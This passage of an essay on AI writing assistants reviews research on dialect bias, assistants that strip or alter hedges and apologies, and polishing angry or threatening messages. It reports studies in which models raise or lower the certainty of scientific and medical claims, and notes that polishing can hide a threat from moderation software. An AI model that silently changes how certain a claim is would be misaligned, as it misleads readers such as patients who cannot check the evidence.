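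Later work suggests that ranking applicants can make this worse. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same intent for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between the dialects' ratings grew when a model rated both tweets together, as it might when comparing two candidates. The three models date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

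These results don't carry over automatically to Meera. Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and found that a general dislike of dialect could not explain the stereotypes. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, come closer to her case, with 260 sentences in four versions, including Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English. They measured how readily ten open models described the speaker, as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, with particular adjectives:

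q = score(adjective | dialect) − score(adjective | standard American English)

The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so a q of 0.18 makes an adjective about 20% more likely. These are the averages:

| Role and type of adjective | Nigerian Pidgin | Nigerian Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant, negative | +0.181 | −0.071 |
| Tenant, positive | +0.098 | +0.159 |
| Neighbour, negative | +0.086 | −0.236 |
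| Neighbour, positive | +0.063 | −0.018 |
| Roommate, negative | +0.112 | −0.180 |
| Roommate, positive | +0.071 | +0.024 |

Pidgin made negative adjectives more likely in every role, and made "foreign" more than twice as likely for a neighbour. But it also made positive adjectives more likely, and raised the likelihood of "loud" and "quiet" by almost the same amount, so part of the effect may come from the model processing Pidgin poorly rather than from bias against its speakers.

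Abdullah and Orji report that the models favoured Nigerian Standard English in tenants but penalized it in neighbours and roommates. Their table doesn't support the claim of a penalty. The average of q over all the adjectives is negative for those two roles mainly because the models used negative adjectives less, which is good for the speaker. On these figures, Nigerian Standard English did better than standard American English in all three roles.

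An LLM wrote the Nigerian sentences, however, and two Nigerian speakers checked them. The American versions were paraphrases of tweets, and they were less predictable to the models than the Nigerian Standard ones. The result may therefore reflect the formality of the writing more than the dialect. Even so, the experiment gives no reason to think that Nigerians who write formally must sound American for these models to accept their writing.

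### Whether helping one writer harms others

Some readers will still think less of Meera for writing "do the needful", and an assistant that removes the phrase can help her avoid that judgment. But removing it could also make the prejudice more accurate, and so more persistent. Suppose 100 strong and 100 weak applicants apply for a job, and 40 in each group use the phrase (the numbers are invented for illustration). An employer who sees it learns nothing about the applicant's ability. If assistants then remove it for 30 of the strong applicants and 10 of the weak ones, 10 strong and 30 weak applicants still use it. An employer who treats the phrase as a sign of a weak applicant will now be right three times out of four, and will misjudge the 10 strong applicants who still use it.

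If strong and weak applicants use assistants equally, the phrase stays uninformative. But they may well use them unequally. Freelancer.com, for example, offers its AI writing tool only to workers with a paid membership.

AI assistants have changed how formal English sounds, which can also harm writers who seldom use them. In April 2024 the American investor Paul Graham wrote that the word "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Many Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school, and some saw in his remark the same suspicion that African students face abroad. Ugwuanyi found that in a large collection of online news, "delve into" became nearly three times as common in 2023 and was most frequent in Asian varieties such as Malaysian and Indian English. Esther Airemionkhale, a Nigerian doctoral researcher who took part in the discussion by Ugwuanyi and colleagues,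 rarely uses AI to write but now avoids "delve" and "underscore" in case reviewers think a machine wrote her work.

A writer who wants the standard version should still get it. The prejudice is the reader's, and it would be unfair to ask Meera to risk a job so that employers might one day get used to her phrases. The harm to others is a better reason not to remove the phrases by default. Much Indian business email goes to other Indians, and replacing "kindly" there protects nobody from prejudice and makes the word rarer among people who understand it. When the reader is abroad, the assistant could add a note, as with Haruka's apologies, and let Meera decide.

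Employers can do more about the prejudice itself. A company that screens applications with an LLM can submit the same application in two varieties of English and see whether the score changes, a test that applicants usually can't run.

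## Removing hedges and apologies

An assistant that replaces "kindly" protects Meera from a prejudiced reader by changing her English. In December 2015, a browser extension called Just Not Sorry offered women a similar trade-off. It underlined words such as "just", "sorry", "actually" and "I think" in Gmail, the way a spelling checker marks mistakes.

### The dispute over Just Not Sorry

The extension's creator, Tami Reiss, ran a software consultancy. According to Gulf News' *The ‘Just Not Sorry’ app is particularly useful for women at workplace*, her premise was that women use these words to soften demands or be likeable, and devalue themselves by doing so. Writers who hovered over an underlined word saw a short warning. One, quoted in the blog post *Let’s Stop Telling Women How to Speak* (2015), was the economist Sylvia Ann Hewlett's claim that frequent use of "sorry" "makes you appear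 unfit for leadership". The extension soon had 53,000 downloads. Its page in Google's store, Def Method's *Just Not Sorry*, lists about 20,000 users, though the extension was last updated in November 2022.

Writers could ignore the underlining and send the email unchanged, so critics mostly objected to the norm itself. The British linguist Deborah Cameron, whom the same blog post quotes, said the extension assumed a "deficit model" of women's language. She knew of no compelling evidence that women say "sorry" more than men. Even if they do, she argued, men may be apologizing too little. Months earlier, in a post excerpted in Language Log's *Un justified*, she had compared such advice to beauty advice that makes women anxious about their bodies. The National reports that she also said Nike did not choose the slogan "Just Do It" to sound weak.

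Women of Influence, a Canadian organization for professional women, defended the extension as a way to notice a habit and decide whether to change it. It agreed that nobody should delete every "sorry".

Both sides could cite research. In *Language and Woman's Place* (1975), the American linguist Robin Lakoff argued that girls learn a tentative style, with many hedges and extra politeness, and that people later take them less seriously because of it. Lakoff relied mainly on her own intuitions and on speech she heard around her. Forty years later, in Business Insider's *There's a war on the way women talk*, she said there was no empirical proof that women use such language more than men. She saw the problem as people listening to women more critically.

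In a study published in 1980, William O'Barr and Bowman Atkins looked for Lakoff's features in recordings of American trials. Some women used few of them and some men used many. Use of the features depended more on a witness's social standing and experience of court than on sex, so O'Barr and Atkins renamed the style "powerless" language. In related experiments, people found both male and female witnesses less credible when they gave the same testimony in this style.

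That supports Reiss's view that a tentative style puts people at a disadvantage, but it gives no reason to warn women in particular. The style also included hesitations and intensifiers, so we can't tell from the experiments how much of the disadvantage came from hedges. Dropping the hedges may also hurt women in a different way. A reader's comment at Language Log quotes the linguist Deborah Tannen, who wrote that a woman who adapts her style to a position of authority risks seeming less feminine.

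### Two jobs for the same word

The New Zealand linguist Janet Holmes studied how often people use hedges in conversation and what the hedges do. She distinguished uses that express how sure the speaker is from uses that maintain the relationship with the listener. She also showed that "I think" can introduce either a firm opinion or a tentative one, depending partly on intonation, which an email lacks.

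For a writing assistant, the difference between the two jobs matters more than the writer's gender. Suppose Sam hasn't yet asked Priya about the Friday call, and also wants Dana to approve the leave by Tuesday:

| With the hedge | Without it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "I think Priya can take the Friday call." | "Priya can take the Friday call." | The claim. Sam now vouches for something Sam hasn't checked. |
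| "Sorry, could you just approve this by Tuesday?" | "Could you approve this by Tuesday?" | The tone. Sam wants the same thing by the same day. |

If Priya is on holiday, the shorter version of the first sentence is false, and Dana may have nobody to take the call. The second sentence is a request, so it can't be true or false. Just Not Sorry underlines "I think", "sorry" and "just" alike because it matches words without analysing how they are used.

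People often defend their hedges as a way to show consideration for the reader. A writer for rabble.ca uses "just" and "I think" when asking strangers for favours, out of regard for their relative positions. Some hedges express doubt and show consideration at once. "I think we should delay the launch" may express real doubt or spare the feelings of a boss who wants to go ahead, and often only the writer knows which.

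### How models change the certainty of a claim

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models change the first kind of hedge in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They gave five models 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models either paraphrased each sentence or rewrote it for a new audience (New York Times readers for the science, patients for the radiology). Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged which version sounded more certain. On a sample of 240 pairs, its judgments were closer to the average human judgment than a typical person's were, although people often disagreed.

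Even when the models only had to paraphrase the scientific findings, they changed the certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases. In the radiology sentences, four of the five models raised certainty at least 1.5 times as often as they lowered it. The errors can also accumulate. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, which is a concern if several people in turn run the same text through an assistant.

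The tendency to overstate is not universal, however. The researchers also tried larger models on the newspaper task, with these results:

| Model | Made more certain | Made less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |

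GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them. A user who switches from Gemini to GPT may therefore exchange overstatement for understatement.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, studied longer medical texts. They marked 9,184 expressions such as "possible" in "possible pneumonia" across 1,200 clinical documents, and had three models summarize each document for another clinician or rewrite it for the patient. Where a model still mentioned the condition, it kept the original level of certainty only 34 to 46% of the time. It turned 38 to 45% of the expressions into flat statements and made only 1 to 2% more tentative. Explicitly instructing the models to preserve uncertainty raised the best preservation rate to 62.5%.

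These figures probably overstate the loss of doubt. More than a third of the marked expressions were words such as "no" and "denies", which rule out a condition instead of expressing doubt about it. The researchers also found the expressions with a word list, so a version for patients that expressed the same doubt in unlisted words may have counted as a flat statement. The closest figure from Belem and colleagues is lower, with their models raising the certainty of the more tentative radiology sentences in 25 to 30% of cases. Even at that rate, a report with four tentative findings would, on average, lose some of the doubt from about one of them.

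The models can often identify how much doubt is expressed by the hedges they remove. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate the certainty of single expressions on a five-level scale, it chose the right level 78% of the time. But a model that can label "possible" correctly may still drop the word when asked to write something short and fluent.

### What clinicians do with AI drafts

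Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, studied notes from University of California Health, where software from two companies drafts notes from conversations with patients. The researchers compared 62,811 sections of these drafts with the versions that clinicians signed. Where clinicians replaced some of the draft's wording, they added 10,381 hedges and removed 6,990.

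This looks like a clear preference for more doubt, but the replacements were also longer:

| | Wording that clinicians replaced | Their replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 6,990 | 10,381 |
| Average words per section | 3.80 | 5.45 |
| Hedges per 100 words | 2.9 | 3.0 |

Clinicians hedged at almost the same rate as the drafts but wrote more. This difference in length also affects a second result, that 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 more certain. The researchers' word list has 386 terms that signal uncertainty and only 46 that signal certainty, so longer text tends to look more uncertain. The list also includes "or" and "if", which often have nothing to do with doubt.

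Individual substitutions are better evidence. Clinicians most often changed "likely" to "possibly", which they did 71 times. The reverse change is not among the ten most common. Some clinicians clearly thought the drafts were too confident, although 71 is a small number in so many notes. It is unknown whether clinicians added or removed more hedges overall, because they also deleted 216,199 whole sentences and the researchers don't report how many hedges those contained.

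The software may not have removed any doubt, because it works from conversations, and a doctor who tells a patient "it's a virus" might write "likely viral" in the notes. Some medical hedges also don't describe the evidence. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which clinicians said that phrases such as "low suspicion" can protect them legally. An assistant that preserved every hedge would also preserve those written for legal protection.

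### Whether confident writing pays

If readers reward confidence, writers have a reason to let an assistant remove their doubts. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance?*, tested this with AI reviewers and 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident version and a hedged version, under instructions to keep the scientific content the same. Six LLMs then reviewed the versions separately and scored them from 1 to 10. These are the results for three of the reviewers:

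| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% |

All six preferred the confident versions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, 21% of papers would have passed the threshold for acceptance only in the confident version, and 2.8% only in the hedged one. To separate the effect of hedges from that of words such as "clearly", the researchers added hedges alone to the confident versions, and scores fell with all three reviewers they tested. Whether the English had features typical of native or non-native writers made little difference, which is mildly reassuring for people like Meera.

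The hedged versions were extreme, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words against 1.5 in the original papers. All six reviewers scored them below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions, which had hedges removed, significantly higher than the originals. An author whose paper already has few hedges may gain nothing by removing them.

The hedged papers had the same experiments and data as the originals, and a reviewer should be able to check them. A defender of the AI reviewers could still say that the hedged papers claimed less. In the researchers' example, a method that works "while preserving" a paper's content becomes one that works "while seeking to preserve" it, and a reader may reasonably wonder whether the attempt succeeded. But if reviewers score the wording instead of the evidence, authors who describe their doubts honestly will lose out to those who hide them.

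Evidence from conversations gives less support to the advice to stop hedging. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while an adviser tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was often wrong. Some advisers were people paid for succeeding, and others were LLMs from 2024. The human advisers hedged roughly 40% more often than the models. Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advice 67.5% of the time and human advice 59.9% of the time.

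Quiz advisers who hedged more were not followed less, while emphatic words such as "absolutely" and "completely" predicted success. The researchers did not vary the wording at random, so this link may have another cause. Advising someone in a quiz also differs from writing to a colleague. Still, the result suggests that deleting "I think" may do less for a writer's authority than Just Not Sorry implied.

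Misplaced confidence also made people less likely to follow Claude's advice. After quiz takers resisted Claude's arguments for an answer they were sure was wrong, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop for human advisers.

### Who pays for a missing or an extra hedge

Models also hedge and apologize too much, as in the hedged praise that Zhao and Hawkins studied and the apologetic drafts in the Japanese and American email experiment. The evidence is thinner for requests than for claims, because none of these experiments gave a model a request someone had already written and counted the softeners it added. Opinions can also become less certain, as when heavily assisted essays became more neutral.

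These results may be consistent with each other if models follow the habits of each kind of text. Belem and colleagues suggest something similar, since science journalism tends to favour confident claims and radiology reports have their own conventions for expressing degrees of doubt. Business letters are full of apologies. If models do follow these habits, a single "confidence" setting would be a poor remedy, because a writer may want fewer apologies without any change to the claims.

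An unnecessary softener mostly hurts the writer. Dana may find Sam oddly distant, but will still understand the request. Sam can also judge the risk, and may prefer to sound too polite rather than too blunt. This is a good reason to let writers decide whether to use softeners, including women who would like to use fewer of them. But telling all women to stop apologizing makes them responsible for other people's prejudice.

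When an assistant removes a hedge that expresses real doubt, the reader is usually the one harmed. A patient who reads "pneumonia" instead of "possible pneumonia" can't examine the scan, and may see no reason to have another test. The writer may even benefit for a while, as the researchers who wrote the confident papers did. Because the reader bears much of the risk, the writer's approval justifies removing the hedge less than it justifies a change of tone.

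Too much hedging can also harm readers. A patient may take a heavily hedged report as a sign that the doctor is indecisive, and a hedge added only to prevent a lawsuit gives the patient very little information. But the person who knows the evidence should decide whether to remove a hedge.

Telling an assistant to preserve certainty only partly works. When Belem and colleagues added this instruction to others about preserving meaning and inventing nothing, increases and decreases in certainty became roughly balanced, but about 40% of the rewritten scientific findings still became more or less certain. An assistant would be more reliable if it compared its finished rewrite with the original and listed every claim whose certainty had changed. If Sam asked for a more confident email, it could delete "sorry" and "just", keep "I think", and ask whether Priya has agreed to take the call.

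## Polishing angry and rude messages

Just Not Sorry removed softeners, but a person who writes in anger may want an assistant to add some. Suppose Leila, who rents a flat with a mould problem, writes to her landlord:

> This is the FOURTH time I've written about the mould. My son has been in hospital with asthma and you have done NOTHING!! Fix it by Friday or I'm reporting you to the council.

She asks an assistant to polish the message, which means improving it while keeping its meaning, and gets back something like:

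> I am following up on my earlier messages about the mould. My son has recently had some health problems, so I would be grateful if you could look into this at your earliest convenience.

The landlord will find this version more pleasant and easier to ignore. Leila may not miss the capital letters, but this version also leaves out the count of her messages and any mention of the hospital, the deadline and the council.

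Suppose a man keeps writing to a former girlfriend who has told him to stop. His latest message is "Answer me, you stupid cow. I know where you work." An assistant might turn it into "I would really appreciate a reply. I know where you work." The message is still a threat, but without the insult, a moderator looking for abuse may miss it.

### How much hostility survives

In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) tested how well readers can still detect hostility after polishing. They used 33,841 tweets, comments, requests and other English texts from public datasets. People had already rated them for six social signals: intensity of emotion, politeness, toxicity (roughly, how hostile or abusive a comment is), irony, empathy and distress. Chen and Chen used texts labelled for topic and for positive or negative sentiment to check whether the content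 survived.

Four small open models, three Qwen and one Llama, then polished the messages. Three of the models also rewrote them in response to separate requests to fix only the grammar, to sound more professional, or to polish while preserving the writer's exact tone. As a control, translation software turned each message into German and back, which changes the wording without trying to improve it.

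The readers were programs, trained on unpolished messages to predict people's ratings. For each signal, Chen and Chen calculated

retention = corr(reading of polished message, people's rating) / corr(reading of original, people's rating)

where people's rating is always of the original message. The correlation is 1 if the program ranks the messages in the same order as people did. For toxicity, it was 0.830 on the original messages and 0.345 after Llama-3.1-8B had polished them, so retention was 0.345 / 0.830, or 42%.

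For example, people had rated one comment 0.17 for toxicity and another 0.89, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the program gave them 0.33 and 0.93. When Llama polished them, it changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". The program then rated the polished comments 0.04 and 0.01, so the more hostile writer now seemed slightly milder than the other.

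The loss depended heavily on the model and the request:

| Request | Qwen3-14B: text changed | Qwen3-14B: toxicity retained | Llama-3.1-8B: text changed | Llama-3.1-8B: toxicity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix only the grammar | 3% | 100% | 6% | 98% |
| Polish | 10% | 94% | 36% | 42% |
| Polish, preserving tone | 2% | 100% | 37% | 64% |
| Make more professional | 29% | 60% | 63% | 28% |

Qwen3-14B preserved the tone by leaving the message almost unchanged, which is of little use to a writer who wants better prose. Llama changed as much of the text as before but retained 64% of the toxicity signal, up from 42%, so Chen and Chen's claim that it largely ignored the request seems harsh.

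Llama's polishing had little effect on most other signals. It retained nearly all of the topic and sentiment and at least 93% of emotional intensity, irony and empathy, but 86% of distress and 67% of politeness. Heavier editing generally removed more toxicity, but it also mattered which words were changed. Translation into German and back changed 21% of the text but retained 92% of the toxicity signal. Llama, by contrast, removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained any, and repeated punctuation from 84%.

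After Llama polished the messages, the program's toxicity scores fell by 1.88 standard deviations for the most toxic fifth and by only 0.16 for the least toxic fifth. Chen and Chen compare this to an audio compressor, which turns down the loud parts of a recording. Polishing also made calm messages seem more distressed, which fits Abdulhai and colleagues' finding that edited essays contained more emotional words.

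### Whether readers can learn to adjust

Chen and Chen distinguish two kinds of loss from polishing, which they call a shift and a collapse. In a shift, every message seems milder by the same amount, so a reader who knows this can assume that every writer was angrier than they sounded. In a collapse, a grumble and a threat might both become "I would appreciate a reply", and nobody can tell from the text which one was the threat.

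To separate them, they trained new programs on polished messages. For toxicity under Llama, this raised the correlation from 0.345 to 0.533, so the share of the loss that the retrained program recovered was

(0.533 − 0.345) / (0.830 − 0.345) = 0.39

or 39%. For politeness it was 54%. Telling an LLM that a message had been polished, and asking it to judge what the original writer felt, recovered only 6% of its own loss on toxicity.

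The test can't establish that no reader could recover the remaining 61% of the information, though Chen and Chen treat it that way. The retrained program learned from fewer than 4,000 messages, and a larger program with more examples might do better. Retraining also doesn't always show the most that a reader could recover. When Chen and Chen retrained a program to judge emotional intensity in the back-translated messages, it did worse than the original program.

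The study didn't test polished text on human readers, who often know things that aren't in the message. A landlord who has already received three complaints can guess that the writer of the fourth is angry, however polite the wording. The models were also small, and they processed each message without the surrounding conversation. The experiment shows that polishing can hide hostility from software, but it doesn't measure how often people using current commercial assistants hide it from each other.

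### What a moderator would miss

Platforms often use software to decide which messages moderators check first. Chen and Chen simulated this with a pool of writers, half of whom had polished their messages with Llama. They defined hostile writers as the most toxic tenth of the pool and counted one as found if the program ranked that writer in its top tenth. The program found 73% of the hostile writers who hadn't polished their messages and 6% of those who had.

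How bad this is depends on what the moderator is looking for. In the simulation, writers count as hostile because of their original messages, which nobody else would see. If polishing turns an insult into a harmless remark, other users are better off and the moderator has arguably missed nothing, but if it turns an open threat into a veiled one, the moderator has missed something important. Nobody rated the polished messages for harm, so the 6% figure may include both kinds of case. The simulation also assigned polishing at random, whereas real harassers might polish less often than other people, or more often once they learn that it gets them past the software.

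Llama also refused to polish 7.5% of the messages in the toxicity set, nearly all of them among the most hostile. Chen and Chen say these refusals silence the writers, but the writers can still send the original messages.

### Whether an angry writer owes the reader politeness

Brown and Levinson explain how people soften threats to face, but not whether they should. In *Appearing Respectful*, the philosopher Buss (1999) argues that they usually should, because good manners are part of treating people with respect. We respect people indirectly when we consider their interests in deciding what to do, but Buss thinks we must also acknowledge their worth directly, which only politeness can do. She imagines a community where people all respect each other's right to choose and act. Someone there could still stare at their fingernails whenever you spoke, and you would rightly feel treated as if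 you didn't matter.

Cheshire Calhoun defends a similar view in *The Virtue of Civility* (2000). For her, being civil means displaying respect, tolerance or consideration, and a display works only if the other person can recognize it. This gives people a reason to follow shared conventions even when they seem arbitrary.

On this view, Leila shouldn't call her landlord names, and her message doesn't. Buss also accepts that more pressing duties, such as saving a life, can justify rudeness. A child's asthma is a strong reason to risk offence. Buss adds that a code of manners can itself be bad manners. Her example is an Indian caste code that required Untouchables to call themselves "your humble dog" when speaking to Brahmins. An assistant that taught tenants to plead while leaving landlords' letters blunt would have a much milder form of the same fault.

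Politeness does not make the message to the former girlfriend any more acceptable. Buss says that courtesy towards a person becomes an empty gesture when someone is evidently harming them. The polished threat sounds respectful, but its writer is still ignoring her request to be left alone.

Philippa Foot raised a more basic doubt in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). Rules of etiquette apply to people whether or not they care about them. Someone who answers a formal invitation in the first person instead of the third breaks the rule even if they think it's silly. But Foot denied that the rule alone gives them a reason to obey it. Leila could likewise accept that her capital letters are bad form and still ask why she should care.

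Buss would answer that courtesy, like keeping a promise, isn't optional, because respecting the other person's dignity requires it. This is a good reason to avoid insults, but a weaker one to avoid capital letters, which show little about whether Leila respects her landlord. Her argument also doesn't fully answer Foot, who also asked whether morality itself gives reasons to people who don't care about it. The man who frightens his former girlfriend may not care about morality, and a warning that his message sounds rude won't give him a reason to stop. The company that makes his assistant has reasons not to help him, whatever he cares about.

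### When anger is the right response

A defender of Leila's original message could say that a polite version misrepresents what has happened to her. In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan (2018) starts from a 1965 debate in which the writer James Baldwin described what Black Americans had suffered. His opponent, the conservative editor William F. Buckley, largely accepted the description but warned that anger would only make things worse for Black Americans. Srinivasan replies that anger can be apt (a fitting response to the facts) even if it makes things worse. She says it is apt only if someone has done a real moral wrong and the angry person knows of it, is angry because of it, and is angry in proportion to it.

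Leila's anger seems apt. If the landlord has ignored three messages while her son fell ill, he has wronged her, and two words in capitals are hardly out of proportion. The man's anger is not apt, because his former girlfriend does not wrong him by refusing to reply. Srinivasan also says that defending apt anger does not require defending violence, and the same presumably applies to threats of violence.

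Srinivasan thinks apt anger has value because it is a way to appreciate an injustice rather than merely know about it, and because it calls on others to recognize the wrong. People who must suppress it to protect themselves lose that value. She calls being forced to choose between apt anger and self-protection "affective injustice", and thinks it falls most heavily on people already stereotyped as shrill or violent. An assistant makes the choice easier, since softening a message now takes one click. But if it softens every complaint by default, it chooses restraint for the writer.

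One objection is that Leila can feel as angry as she likes and still write a calm letter. Srinivasan answers that for many people a raised voice is part of being angry, so they can't keep the feeling and drop the behaviour. This answer fits a spoken quarrel better than an email, which Leila can write in a fury and revise an hour later. A stronger reply is that anger is also a way of communicating. If the landlord never learns that Leila is angry, her anger can't serve as a call for him to recognize what he did.

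Paytas (2022), in *Aptness Isn't Enough*, argues that people should abandon anger even when it fits the facts. Srinivasan herself accepts that giving up anger is sometimes worth it, but offers no general rule for when. Her argument shows that "this will annoy your landlord" isn't enough to settle whether Leila should send the original, though it doesn't show that she should.

### Evidence that softer wording helps

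The best-known experimental evidence for softening messages comes from October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, paired 1,574 Americans with opponents on gun control for an online chat. In some pairs, GPT-3 regularly offered one person three rewordings of a message before they sent it. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send a rewording, edit it, or keep the original. Writers accepted a rewording about two-thirds of the time.

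Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher for feeling heard and respected. They also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect opponents' views in general. The writers themselves did not report a better conversation, and views on guns changed no more than in ordinary chats. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

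The assistant offered rewordings at fixed intervals, regardless of tone, so many of the original messages may have been civil already. The chats were also between strangers who disagreed about a policy, and neither had wronged the other. Telling a landlord "I understand that you are busy" might make him feel heard, but it would also give him an excuse.

Later work suggests that politeness is only part of what helps. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, used an LLM to vary political messages and studied the replies from people in the United States and Britain. A better tone, giving reasons and showing willingness to compromise each improved the replies. Combined, they made a high-quality reply 1.6 to 2 times as likely, again without changing anyone's political attitudes. An assistant that removes Leila's reasons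 along with her capital letters may lose some of the benefit.

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, tested Google's "smart replies", short ready-made answers that a user can send with a tap. They had 219 pairs discuss a policy issue and randomly chose who could use the replies. Using more smart replies led people's partners to rate them as more cooperative and feel closer to them. But people who suspected their partner of using the replies rated that partner worse. Suspicion correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22), and people may have become suspicious because they already found their partner cold.

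In a second experiment, with 291 pairs, suggestions with a negative tone made conversations more negative than Google's suggestions did. However, Google's suggestions didn't make conversations significantly more positive than having no suggestions.

### What readers think once they know

LLMs can now write the whole message, and readers judge the sender harshly when they find out. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 Americans an email from "Alex", such as a thank-you note or a job application, and asked for their impression of Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and politeness. ChatGPT had written all the emails, but participants learned different things about them:

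| What participants learned | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex may have used AI to write it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

The scores are standardized, so 0 is about average. People who learned nothing about AI judged Alex as if no AI had been involved. Those who knew it was possible behaved as if the chance were p, where

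p = (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39)

or roughly one in five. Zhu and Molnar call such impressions overly positive, since 46% of participants had themselves used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But that is a share of people, not of messages. On average, participants had done so on only about 2 days in 14, so one in five may not be too low a guess. The complete lack of suspicion among people who had no reminder is more striking.

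The researchers repeated the experiment with 654 people and new messages, including an apology for a cancelled dinner. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the penalty arose because readers thought the sender had made less mental effort and that the text reflected the sender's feelings less accurately.

In both experiments, the AI had supposedly written the entire message, so neither tested polishing. In a survey experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a penalty for AI-assisted messages too. Zhu and Molnar cite earlier work on apologies in which the penalty was smaller when AI had only translated the text or fixed its grammar. If the same holds for complaints, Leila risks less by having an assistant fix her punctuation than by having it choose her tone.

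The landlord could also read Leila's courtesy differently after discovering that she used AI. People treat a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character, according to *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025). A landlord who knows that software adds "I would be grateful" to everything can't tell whether Leila is patient or about to call the council. This is also a problem for Calhoun's view, because a display of respect communicates little if the reader doubts that the writer meant it.

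### Different edits for writers, readers and moderators

Leila wants the mould gone, and probably wants the landlord to know that he has behaved badly. An assistant could serve both aims by removing what makes her easy to dismiss and keeping everything that makes her hard to ignore:

> I have now written to you four times about the mould. My son has been in hospital with asthma, and you have done nothing. If you don't start repairs by Friday, I will report you to the council.

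This letter is still angry, although it contains no capitals, exclamation marks or insults. A program that relies on those signs might rate it as mild, but a landlord would not. Leila should also be able to keep the capitals, since she will live with the consequences.

The landlord and an employee who opens fifty complaints a day both have an interest in not being abused, but they also need to know which complaints are urgent. To avoid the abuse, they could use their own software to soften incoming mail and still open the original when they need the exact words. They can't recover those words if the writer's assistant has already removed them.

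The former girlfriend needs the man's exact words more than anyone. They show her, and the police if she goes to them, how angry he is. A polished version may frighten her just as much but make it harder to convince anyone else that she has reason to be afraid. Her need for the original wording should outweigh his wish for a better message, so the assistant should decline to polish it.

Letting moderators read the drafts that people wrote before polishing would show them more, but people would then be judged on words they had decided not to send, which would punish the restraint that platforms want to encourage. Chen and Chen note that polishing gives writers some privacy, and that someone could use their own measurements to build a tool that hides hostility from moderators. It would be safer for platforms to give less weight to swearing and more to what a message does. For example, "I know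 where you work" is a threat when it comes from a man the reader has asked to stop writing, and his earlier messages show that better than his tone does.

An assistant often lacks that record, and "I know where you work" could also come from a friend offering a lift, so the assistant will sometimes polish a threat without recognizing it. But it can at least avoid treating anger as the warning sign. If it refused every message that contained swearing or all caps, it would turn away many people like Leila and still help a harasser who wrote politely.

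## Autistic workers who ask for advice on tone

Readers can also see anger in a message when the writer wasn't angry. Many autistic people prefer direct, literal language, which colleagues may mistake for rudeness. *NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios et al., 2025) gives the example "I don't like your idea at all", which the writer may mean as a neutral opinion but the reader may take as harsh criticism. Such misunderstandings can have serious consequences at work. *Workplace Ambiguity and Technology Support for Autistic and IDD Workers* (Curry, Singh et al., 2026) cites a study in which close to a third of 315 autistic adults said they had been fired from a job.

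Some autistic workers ask an assistant how a message will sound or to make it sound right. Unlike users who want their grammar checked and their tone left alone, these workers want the assistant to explain or apply a communication norm.

### A chatbot and a disguised human

Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *It’s the only thing I can trust*, gave 11 autistic workers two chatbots and had them ask about communication problems from their own jobs. One chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The other was a graduate student typing replies, although participants believed both were automated. They talked to each in turn, for up to ten minutes at a time, and rated the conversations from 1 to 7:

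| | GPT-4 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.75 | 4.20 |
| Understanding | 6.05 | 4.75 |
| Dependability | 5.55 | 4.40 |
| Intention to use it in future | 6.00 | 4.35 |

Nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT-4 to the student. GPT-4 had answered faster and at greater length, so the researchers delayed its replies and limited their length for the last five participants, but the gap in ratings grew.

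Nine participants liked GPT-4's clear layout, often in numbered steps. Seven mentioned speed and six mentioned privacy. Five said they had no other source of help with communication at work, and one no longer asked her husband because his advice was "pretty hurtful". The student's frequent follow-up questions put seven people off. Jang and colleagues note that many of these reasons concern how the advice was delivered more than its content.

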